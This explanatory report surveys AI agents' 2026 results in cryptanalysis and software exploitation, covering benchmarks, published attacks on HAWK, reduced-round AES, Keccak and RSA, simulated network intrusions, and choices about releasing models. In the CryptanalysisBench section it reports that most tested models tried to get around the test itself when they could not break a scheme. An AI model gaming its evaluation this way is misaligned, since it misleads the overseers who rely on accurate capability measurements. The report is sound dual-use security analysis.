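# AI agents that break cryptography and exploit software: dual-use risks and release decisions

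## What these agents do, and why finding a flaw serves both attack and defence

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running code, reading the result and trying again, while the software around it manages the work. During 2026 agents became good at two kinds of security work that had belonged to small groups of specialists. One is cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on cryptographic schemes, which are mathematical methods for keeping data secret or proving who sent it. The other is the search for mistakes in ordinary programs that let an outsider in. Both are dual use, meaning the same result can help one person repair a system and another break into it.

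AI agents' ability to find new attacks on cryptography is very recent. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, excluded attacks on cryptography from their survey as "currently beyond AI's capabilities". In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two new attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

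### What it means to break a cryptographic scheme

A scheme consists of a method, which is usually public, and a key, a long number that only the right people hold. When someone opens a bank's web page, the browser uses a digital signature scheme to check that the page comes from the bank. It then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher, in which both sides hold the same key. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001.

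The browser and the bank have had no earlier contact, so they must first agree on that key while others may be listening. Public-key schemes make this possible by using calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the fact that anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the product is extremely slow. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that such problems must stay hard. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would factor such products efficiently, so NIST has been choosing post-quantum schemes, which rely on other problems.

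An attacker can always try every key, so a scheme's security depends on how many tries that takes. Cryptographers count the tries in powers of two because each extra bit of key doubles the work. AES-128, for example, has 2^128 possible keys. Breaking a scheme means finding a method that takes fewer steps than its designers promised, and a break can be theoretical or practical. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 test problems for AI cryptanalysis, gives the example of an attack that takes 2^90 steps on a scheme with a claimed strength of 128 bits. This attack is theoretical because it refutes the designers' claim but takes too many steps for anyone to run. A practical attack is one that somebody can carry out. The size of the gap is hard to see from the exponents, so the table converts some of them into time on one machine that does a billion steps a second.

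| Steps | Time on one machine | An attack of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | less than a thousandth of a second | AES cut down to 5 rounds |
| 2^38 | 5 minutes | HAWK-256, after the 2026 attack |
| 2^40 | 18 minutes | AES cut down to 6 rounds |
| 2^64 | 585 years | HAWK-256, before the 2026 attack |
| 2^89 | 20 billion years | AES cut down to 7 rounds, after the 2026 attack |
| 2^100 | 40 trillion years | AES cut down to 7 rounds, before the 2026 attack |

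These times are only a guide, since one step of a real attack may take much longer than a billionth of a second, and an attacker may own many machines. A thousand machines would cut the 585 years to seven months, but even a million would need 40 million years for 2^100 steps. Fluri and colleagues treat attacks that need more than 2^60 steps as infeasible. That limit suits a benchmark, but a government could probably go somewhat further.

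One of the two attacks that Anthropic published is on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no product uses yet. It recovers a key for the small version, HAWK-256, about 67 million times faster than experts had thought possible. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack code finishes in a few hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge. The attack remains impractical against the larger keys meant for real use. Green also explains a possible repair. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but it would remove most of the efficiency that was HAWK's whole appeal.

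AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, ten of them in AES-128. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. As the table shows, adding one round turns an attack that takes minutes into one that would never finish. Mythos Preview's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. But it would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing (about 4 followed by 31 zeros), so it doesn't affect people who use AES. By contrast, SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process when researchers broke it completely in 2022 with an hour of computing on an ordinary machine.

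### How a mistake in a program becomes a break-in

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to 3,000 dental practices, and patients log in to see their own records. On one rarely visited page the programmer forgot a check, so a patient who logs in can also open other people's records. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. For years nobody notices it. Then somebody writes a short program that uses the mistake to copy every record a practice holds. This program is an exploit. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the company does not know about it and so has no fix.

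Eventually a researcher tells the company about the flaw. Its programmer adds the missing check in an afternoon and sends out a corrected version, called a patch. Some practices install it overnight. Those that wait for the technician's next visit are in more danger than before until they install it, because anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the mistake was.

Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two products whose makers patch quickly. Firefox fixes appeared in the public source code a median of 19 days before their release to users. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of enrolled devices. Business software often goes unpatched for weeks or months, and medical devices and industrial controls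 may have to wait for a fixed maintenance date. Defenders used to have some protection because an expert needed weeks to work back from a patch to an exploit. Agents have cut that to hours in some cases.

### Flaws that a patch removes and flaws that it cannot reach

Suppose the booking program encrypts its records, and someone finds a way to read them anyway. The programmer may have made a mistake in implementing a sound scheme, for instance by generating keys that an outsider can guess. The company can fix this implementation flaw in its own code, as it did with the missing check. But if the scheme itself is weak, every program that implements it correctly has the same flaw. This is a design flaw, and everyone who uses the scheme, including the company, has to switch to a different one.

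NIST's glossary counts the search for either coding errors or mathematical weaknesses as cryptanalysis, and agents have found both. Mythos Preview first found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The later HAWK attack concerns the mathematics, as do the undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI say those undisclosed weaknesses "have always existed".

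A design flaw in a widely used scheme is worse than an ordinary vulnerability. Fluri and colleagues note that a single break undermines every system built on the scheme at once, and that standards are built into hardware, protocols and firmware that take years to change. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that bringing new algorithms into use takes 10 to 20 years. This is slow partly because both ends of a connection have to support the new scheme before either can drop the old one. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues for building systems that can switch algorithms without a rebuild. Ben-Sasson runs a company whose products use a rival family of schemes, but the advice holds whichever family turns out strongest.

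Public-key schemes are more exposed to attack than symmetric ciphers. Green explains that they need a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key holder, that people have found only a handful of such problems, and that too few experts have studied them to be certain no good attacks remain. Symmetric ciphers have a messier structure, and their designers can make it even messier.

Replacing a scheme also does nothing to protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Someone who cannot read an encrypted message today can store it until an attack exists, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". NIST describes it as a reason to prepare for quantum computers early, because health records, financial data and national security information may have to stay secret for decades. The same reasoning applies to an attack that an agent finds and an ordinary computer runs.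 *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an advisory of December 2, 2026, in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. If the dental practices sent their backups over the internet in 2026 and the scheme was broken in 2031, a new scheme in 2032 would protect only the backups made from then on. Signature schemes such as HAWK do not carry this risk, because breaking one lets an attacker forge messages for as long as others accept the scheme but does not reveal the contents of recorded messages.

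The contrast between the two kinds of flaw has exceptions. A coding mistake in a medical device that nobody can update may last as long as a design flaw. The design flaw in HAWK did the public almost no harm because it was found before anyone had deployed the scheme.

### One search, two uses

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a flaw. Both read the code or the specification, guess where it might fail and test the guess. An agent that does this well can help either of them, and the search itself gives no indication of how the person running the agent intends to use the result. Exploits are useful to defenders too, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real and how much harm it could do.

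A developer cannot easily train a model for defence without also making it better at attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic never trained the model specifically for either use. General gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are still separate abilities, and a model can be much stronger at the first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks.

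Once a flaw is found, the defender's job differs from the attacker's. The defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, get it to every user and then move on to the next flaw. The attacker needs only one exploit that works on one target that has not updated, and can fail many times before succeeding. Guo and colleagues argued in 2025, partly because of this asymmetry, that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

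Contests between agents give some reason to doubt that attackers have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports experiments in which agents attacked and defended the same machines at the same time. When a defence counted only if it also kept the service running, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the rate at which attackers got in. But both sides worked under identical conditions, which removed the slow spread of patches that gives attackers much of their advantage outside a contest.

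Evidence from real products points more clearly towards defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared their public vulnerability records with those of Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. Mosk found no rise in exploitation, even though disclosure informs attackers as well as users. But the firms had a tool that their attackers mostly lacked, so the result supports giving defenders a head start and is much weaker evidence about what happens once everyone has the tool. Mosk also could not observe whether users had installed the fixes, and even flaws that attackers are already using stay unpatched for a median of 9 days.

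Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The precedent fits software better than cryptography, because maintainers can correct the mistakes that fuzzers find. If an agent breaks a widely used cipher, attackers can use the result at once, while defenders need years to migrate. In cryptography, the timing of a discovery therefore matters more than the skill of either side. An attack found while a scheme is still a candidate, as HAWK is, helps its designers and gives attackers nothing to steal.

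### What a developer can release or withhold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on choices about access to models. Release involves several such choices, because a developer can publish or hold back each of the following separately.

- The model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model unobserved, and the developer cannot take them back. GLM-5.2, one of the five models that Fluri and colleagues tested, is an open-weight model of this sort.
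- Access to the model through the developer's own service. Here the developer can choose the users, watch for misuse and cut someone off. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.
- The agent software, which hands the model its tasks, runs its code and keeps its notes. It can get more out of a model that is already public. The AES attack came from a model working inside software that an Anthropic researcher had built for the job.
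- The benchmark, a set of test problems with automatic marking. Fluri and colleagues released theirs so that others could track progress. A developer could also train on problems of this kind, and AI Frontiers suggests weakened ciphers as a graded course of exercises for models.
- The findings, meaning the fact that a particular program or scheme has a particular flaw. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues held back the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found, because no patch for them existed yet.
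- The methods, meaning how an attack works and how the agent arrived at it. For the July 2026 attacks Anthropic published full papers, demonstration code for HAWK and a record of the model's reasoning on AES. For the weaknesses they announced on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and did not publish the methods.

Once somebody has published a practical attack in full, restricting the model that found it no longer protects vulnerable systems, because anyone can run the attack without an AI model. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else's agent finds it.

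## Testing what an agent can do against cryptography

Before deciding how widely to release a model, a developer needs to know what it can do. Practical attacks on cryptography are unusually easy to verify because a computer can check whether they recover the key. A theoretical attack takes too long to run, so experts have to check its reasoning, which can take longer than the agent took to produce it.

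### How CryptanalysisBench works

The broadest public test is CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues released in July 2026. It has 191 tasks, and in each one an agent tries to break a real cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes (183) come from four contests in which NIST invited cryptographers to propose new standards and attack one another's proposals. AES is the only contest winner in the benchmark. The losing schemes are good tests because nobody planted their weaknesses, and experts missed some of them for years.

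The tasks fall into two groups. The first has 49 schemes with a published practical attack. The second has 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues found no practical attack or, in four cases, only one too slow for the first group. Many of these 142 may be unbreakable in practice, so failing to break them is weak evidence about a model's ability. The benchmark therefore adds three weakened variants of each scheme in the second group, with shorter keys or fewer rounds. The easiest variants should take 2^30 to 2^40 steps to break and the hardest 2^60 to 2^80. Seven ciphers that were not among the losing schemes, including AES reduced to seven rounds, serve as a long-term target.

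Cryptographers define security through games, and the benchmark implements those games in software. For a signature scheme, one computer (the challenger) generates a secret key and keeps it hidden. The agent works on a separate computer with the scheme's source code and ordinary programming tools. It may ask the challenger to sign messages, as a real attacker might get a victim to do, and it wins by producing a valid signature on a message the challenger never signed. The agent has two hours to write an attack program. The benchmark then runs that program again against fresh keys, so that a lucky guess on the first run doesn't count as a success.

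Some games have only two possible answers, such as which of two messages an encrypted text contains. A random guess is right half the time, so the program has to win at least 17 games out of 20. Guessing alone would achieve that about once in 800 attempts.

Keeping the secrets on a separate computer mattered because most of the models, when they could not break a full-strength scheme, spent their remaining time looking for a way around the test itself. GPT-5.5 did this most persistently. Claude Opus 4.8 usually tried a real attack on its own copy of the scheme and then conceded.

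### The scores, and how to read one of them

Fluri and colleagues tested three Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2. Safeguards blocked the benchmark on two newer models. A scheme counts as broken if either of two runs succeeded. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic and an Anthropic model came first, but the automatic checking leaves little room for favouritism.

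| Model | Schemes with a known practical attack (of 49) | Other schemes, broken in any version (of 142) | Other schemes, broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

On the 49 schemes with known attacks, all five models identified largely the same weaknesses. Their ranking depended mostly on whether they could turn a correct diagnosis into a working program before time ran out. GLM-5.2 was only ten schemes behind the leader, though it broke none that all the others missed. The gap was wider on the remaining schemes, where Mythos 5 broke more than twice as many.

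Older Claude models did far worse. Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, but the next Sonnet version, 4.6, broke 34. Testing only Sonnet 4.5 would have given a developer little warning of what Sonnet 4.6 could do.

The last column needs more care. Across the five models, 14 different schemes fell at full strength, and a headline could fairly report that AI had broken 14 schemes with no known practical attack. A reader would probably take this to mean 14 failed designs. Fluri and colleagues went through the records of the runs and found something more modest:

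- Ten fell to implementation flaws in the sample code that the designers had submitted.
- Two, LIMA and DAGS, fell to gaps in the specification. A programmer could follow the instructions faithfully and still build something insecure.
- Two, SpoC and KINDI, fell to genuine flaws in the design.

The benchmark tested about 135 schemes at full strength, so the share of broken designs is 1.5%, compared with the headline figure of 10%. The description "no known practical attack" is also imprecise, because DAGS is one of four schemes whose published attacks were too slow to qualify for the first group.

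The two design flaws are still real discoveries. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack on SpoC. It recovers the entire secret key, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. KINDI's designers had published a proof that it was secure against a certain kind of attack. Mythos 5 carried out such an attack, exposing an error in the proof. NIST had not chosen either scheme as a standard, so no migration followed.

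### Where the benchmark can mislead

The rules forbade agents to look up attacks, and an audit found no such searches, but a model may remember attacks it read about during training. While working on one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". A score on the first group therefore reflects both discovery and memory, and we cannot fully separate the two from the records.

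Fluri and colleagues looked for a cleaner test in AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The efficient attack on its core was published in May 2026, after the models' training data reportedly ended. They gave six models the problem at five levels of difficulty, with less data for the attacker at each level. Four of the six recovered the secret on at least one of the three easier levels. None solved either of the two hardest, which the published attack solves in about an hour and about 33 hours, and none rediscovered its method. So the models can find attacks they have not read about, but here they fell well short of the best human work. The test covers only one scheme, and Fluri and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

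Knowing a published attack can also lower an agent's score. When Fluri and colleagues gave an agent the paper on a scheme called pqsigrm, the agent pursued the paper's computationally demanding attack and missed a far less demanding one that it had found without the paper.

Some of the weakened variants, most of which Claude Opus 4.8 helped to design, had flaws unrelated to the scheme's original design. One shortened hash function, for example, ignored the last part of its input. Each model got eight or nine wins from such flaws, mainly on the easiest variants. These wins could be a third of the total for GLM-5.2, which broke 24 schemes in some version, but are closer to a seventh for Mythos 5. The faulty variants therefore probably make the weaker models look better than they are.

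A small time budget can understate what an agent can do. Fluri and colleagues reran Mythos 5 with sixteen hours per task instead of two, and its score on the first group rose from 42 to 47. In the second group, it broke at least one version of 75 schemes, up from 61. In about 49 of the 57 tasks that changed from failure to success, the two-hour run had already found the weakness and only lacked the time to finish. None of the five models had broken SIKE, a scheme that researchers broke in 2022, within two hours, but Mythos 5 broke it in 8.9 hours. The longer runs also broke nine more schemes at full strength, mostly through flaws in the implementation rather than the design.

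Finally, the benchmark only counts attacks that run. A model that took a thousand years off a million-year attack would score nothing.

### What a week of work produced: HAWK and seven-round AES

Even sixteen hours is short compared with the effort behind the two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026. Anthropic estimates that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The attacks came from separate research projects that used Mythos Preview. The benchmark tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as a later update (The Hacker News, 2026).

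HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in NIST's process. Several copies of the model, working together, took about 60 hours to find, develop and check an attack on it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the NIST process on July 29, 2026, the day after publication.

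Green calls the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. Green is worried that the model found the attack without inventing new mathematics, by applying specialists' existing tools more thoroughly than they had. Other schemes that few people have studied may be vulnerable to the same approach. The attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

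The AES attack took about a week of nearly autonomous work and a billion tokens (word fragments) of output. In the first runs, the model found nothing and answered that the existing attacks could not be improved. It made progress only after a researcher insisted that it keep looking for new ideas. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

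Checking the method took longer than discovering it. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green finds this result much less interesting than the HAWK one and describes it as a modest improvement on work from 2013. Green adds that because nobody can run the attack, it is unclear whether the speed-up would remain once somebody had worked out every detail. Green expects the shortage of people who can check results of this sort to slow progress on them for a while.

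Anthropic is more confident about a later attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, because that attack can be run. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^86 steps, while Mythos Preview's finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent and gains of less than tenfold against three other schemes. Anthropic described these as preliminary in July.

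### The lattice papers of November 2026

HAWK was a candidate and seven-round AES is a research exercise, but Anthropic's next set of papers, published on November 30, 2026, dealt with two post-quantum standards that organisations are already adopting. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save space and time, they use structured lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic patterns. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

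The main result is asymptotic, which means it describes how an attack's running time grows with the size of the problem. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time, but it could still be slower than an exponential attack at every size people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. The new attack is faster at n = 65,536, where it takes 2^5120 steps and the old one takes 2^65,536.

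ML-KEM and ML-DSA fall on the side of that crossover where the new algorithm is slower than known attacks. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside cryptographers, estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. That is vastly more than known attacks require, and those were already infeasible. The stronger versions of both standards keep n fixed at 256 and add more components, so they never reach the range where the new algorithm would do better. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) cites an MIT cryptographer who says the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

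Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and none for quantum computers on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but have fewer patterns for an attacker to exploit. NIST has also chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for key agreement.

CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. It also mentions a separate attack on structured lattices that needs no quantum computer and runs in slightly less than exponential time. That work builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems must be. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic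 has become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, but still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

CIRG nevertheless advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. A quantum computer far smaller than this attack requires could break the older schemes they replace. The panel also recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

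### Thirteen results for under $1,000 in model use

A group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing has produced evidence that this work does not require a large company, although Anthropic's budgets might suggest otherwise. On November 20, 2026, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reported thirteen practical results on weakened hash functions in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. An attacker may look for a collision (a pair of messages with the same fingerprint) or a preimage (a message that produces a given fingerprint). Eight of the results concern Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, and five concern hash functions built from AES with fewer rounds.

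The best result solves a public challenge, open since 2011, to find a collision in a six-round version of Keccak with a 160-bit fingerprint. The generic method needs about 2^80 steps. The agents' attack needs about 2^49, roughly two billion times fewer, and the contest's official leaderboard now lists the solution. In another result, a laptop found a collision in a hash function built from seven-round AES, in a successful run that lasted nine seconds. The best published attack of the same kind would have taken 2^56 steps. This kind of attack assumes the attacker can choose the function's starting value, which a real application fixes in advance.

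These attacks are much easier to verify than the AES attack of July. Liu and colleagues designed their method around attacks that can be run, and anyone can check their 25 published examples in less than a tenth of a second.

The thirteen results are uneven, though. Two of the preimages use settings outside the contest's official range, as the paper states. A third improves on an existing solution by shortening the message from 517 bits to 477. None of them weakens full SHA-3 or full AES.

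Liu and colleagues put the cost of model use at under $1,000 for all thirteen. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $100,000 per attack, because it leaves out the server clusters that ran the attacks that needed the most computation, and the targets were different. The Tsinghua group also had more expertise to draw on, as its members include Xiaoyun Wang, who led the work that broke the widely used hash function MD5.

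The agents did the derivations and wrote the code, while people chose the targets, supplied the computers and occasionally intervened. The search behind the six-round Keccak collision had stalled until a researcher stepped in. The group mixed open-weight models with commercial ones and has yet to measure what the open-weight models could do alone. It has also released an early version of its agent software. With these caveats, I think the cost figure suggests that the price of using models no longer keeps a university group from doing this work, though a lack of skill or computing power still might.

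### The RSA factoring records

The RSA factoring records of September 2026 came more from engineering than from mathematics. The company behind RSA once published a list of large numbers as a factoring challenge, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

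Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the second record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics processors running at once. Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to those processors. They would otherwise have been idle, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

Websites and banks generally use RSA keys of 2048 bits or more. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) applies the standard formula for the best public factoring method and estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At the speed of the September run, that would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. The formula is rough, and a better factoring method would invalidate the estimate, but no plausible amount of engineering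 could make the current method fast enough.

By the same formula, however, old 1024-bit keys are only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, which puts them within reach of an organisation with a large data centre. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor such keys with even less work, and also reduced the work needed to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure against both attacks.

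### What the published attacks leave untouched

None of these published attacks breaks a current standard at full strength. The table compares the full versions with the ones that agents have attacked.

| Scheme | Furthest published result by an agent | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 encryption | 7 rounds, on paper only | 10 rounds |
| SHA-3 | 6 rounds of Keccak, with a short fingerprint | 24 rounds |
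| LEA | 13 rounds | 24 rounds |
| Serpent | 6 rounds | 32 rounds |
| RSA | 896 bits | 2048 bits or more in current use |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | An attack on paper, slower than older ones | Standard sizes |

The table covers only published research, so it leaves out the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have not named any scheme, so outsiders cannot tell which row would change or whether the table needs a new one. The discoveries came from tests of unreleased models, so the July benchmark scores are already a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do.

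## Testing what an agent can do against software and networks

In a serious break-in, the attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into an exploit, and get from the first machine to the one that holds something valuable. Evaluators test these abilities separately, using tasks that range from short puzzles to simulated company networks.

The most complete public results are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic (2026) published its own measurements in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests.

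### Puzzles, known flaws and working exploits

The easiest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The puzzle's author plants a weakness in a small system and hides a piece of text, the flag, behind it. An agent solves the puzzle by returning the flag, so marking is automatic. Cybench is a public collection of 40 puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic used 35 of them, according to *Section 3*, online notes on the system card. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts, and that Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models.

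*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's harder, expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. A result like this shows that a model can use the techniques. But puzzles are small and always have a solution, so success on them is weak evidence of what a model can do against large programs, which may have no vulnerability to find.

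CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. As with the cryptography tasks, models may have memorized some of these flaws in training, though *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic took steps to limit this. A high score suggests that an agent could quickly turn a public report of a flaw into a demonstration, which is most useful to an attacker during the patch gap.

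Turning a crash into a working exploit takes further work. Anthropic tested this last stage on Firefox 147 by giving the agent crashes in 50 categories and measuring how often it could turn them into an attack. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. The last two rows come from tests on AISI's simulated network.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
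|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 15.2% | 84% |
| Firefox without the two easiest bugs, at least partial success | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| Firefox without the two easiest bugs, attacker's code runs | about 0% | 4.4% |
| Simulated network, average steps completed (of 32) | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network, full intrusions in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |

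The 84% includes attempts that never got as far as running the attacker's code. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a forum post, repeats Anthropic's count of 181 complete exploits for Mythos Preview and two for Opus 4.6, in several hundred attempts. Two easy bugs probably account for most of the 181, since complete successes fell to 4.4% once Anthropic removed them. *Firefox 147*, another page of notes on the card, reports that Mythos Preview got its code to run using four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 relied on one. That is a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the 84% might wrongly conclude that the model could turn almost any Firefox crash into a break-in.

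### Chai and flaws that nobody has reported

Finding a zero-day is harder to score than any of these tests because nobody has a list of the right answers, so someone has to check each vulnerability the agent reports. Memory errors are fairly easy to confirm because the program crashes or a standard tool flags them. Misuse of cryptography gives no such signal, since the program runs normally even when it lets in the wrong person.

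In 2018, a library called node-jose had a flaw in how it checked login tokens, the signed messages that prove a user has logged in. It accepted a verification key that came inside the token, so an attacker could sign a token with their own key and pass the check. The technical standard allowed tokens to carry keys. The library's developers expected each application to decide which keys to trust, while application programmers assumed the library had already done so, and neither piece of code looked wrong by itself.

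In June 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley presented *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent system for finding mistakes of this sort. It builds on differential testing, an old technique that sends the same input to many programs that should behave identically. If one library accepts a token that twenty others reject, something is probably wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer in advance. Earlier tools needed experts to write detailed rules for generating inputs for each protocol. Chai instead uses agents, which already have knowledge of the protocols and can adjust the next input based on how the libraries handled the last one.

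Agents then sort the disagreements, and people review those that look like flaws or ambiguities in the standard. When a library's behaviour is defensible but risky, Chai looks up the applications that depend on it. An agent checks each application for that one problem, which takes much less work than searching all its code for any flaw.

Villa and colleagues ran Chai on 47 libraries, in eight programming languages, that handle website certificates, login tokens or single sign-on. The most serious discoveries were two vulnerabilities in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers confirmed and patched both within hours. Chai also found security bugs in a library that a major web browser uses and in one that comes with major Linux distributions.

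The paper's headline figure of over 100 vulnerabilities calls for more caution, because most of them are in downstream applications and Villa and colleagues describe them as still under investigation. The method also cannot detect a mistake that every library shares, or a design flaw in the cryptography itself, because the libraries behave the same way in those cases.

Mythos had recently audited the same wolfSSL code without finding either vulnerability. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the two searches may have had different budgets and aims. Still, it suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, and that a program may be unsafe even when a strong agent finds nothing wrong with it.

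### Intrusion into a simulated network

Real attackers rarely stop at one machine, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test longer operations. The intrusion has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Long intrusions are difficult because the chance of failure grows with each step. An agent that got each step right 90% of the time, without retries, would complete all 32 in about one attempt out of 29.

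AISI found that Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. That failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office computers that came first.

These April results are out of date. According to gentic.news, AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend AISI had projected, though it did not complete every simulation.

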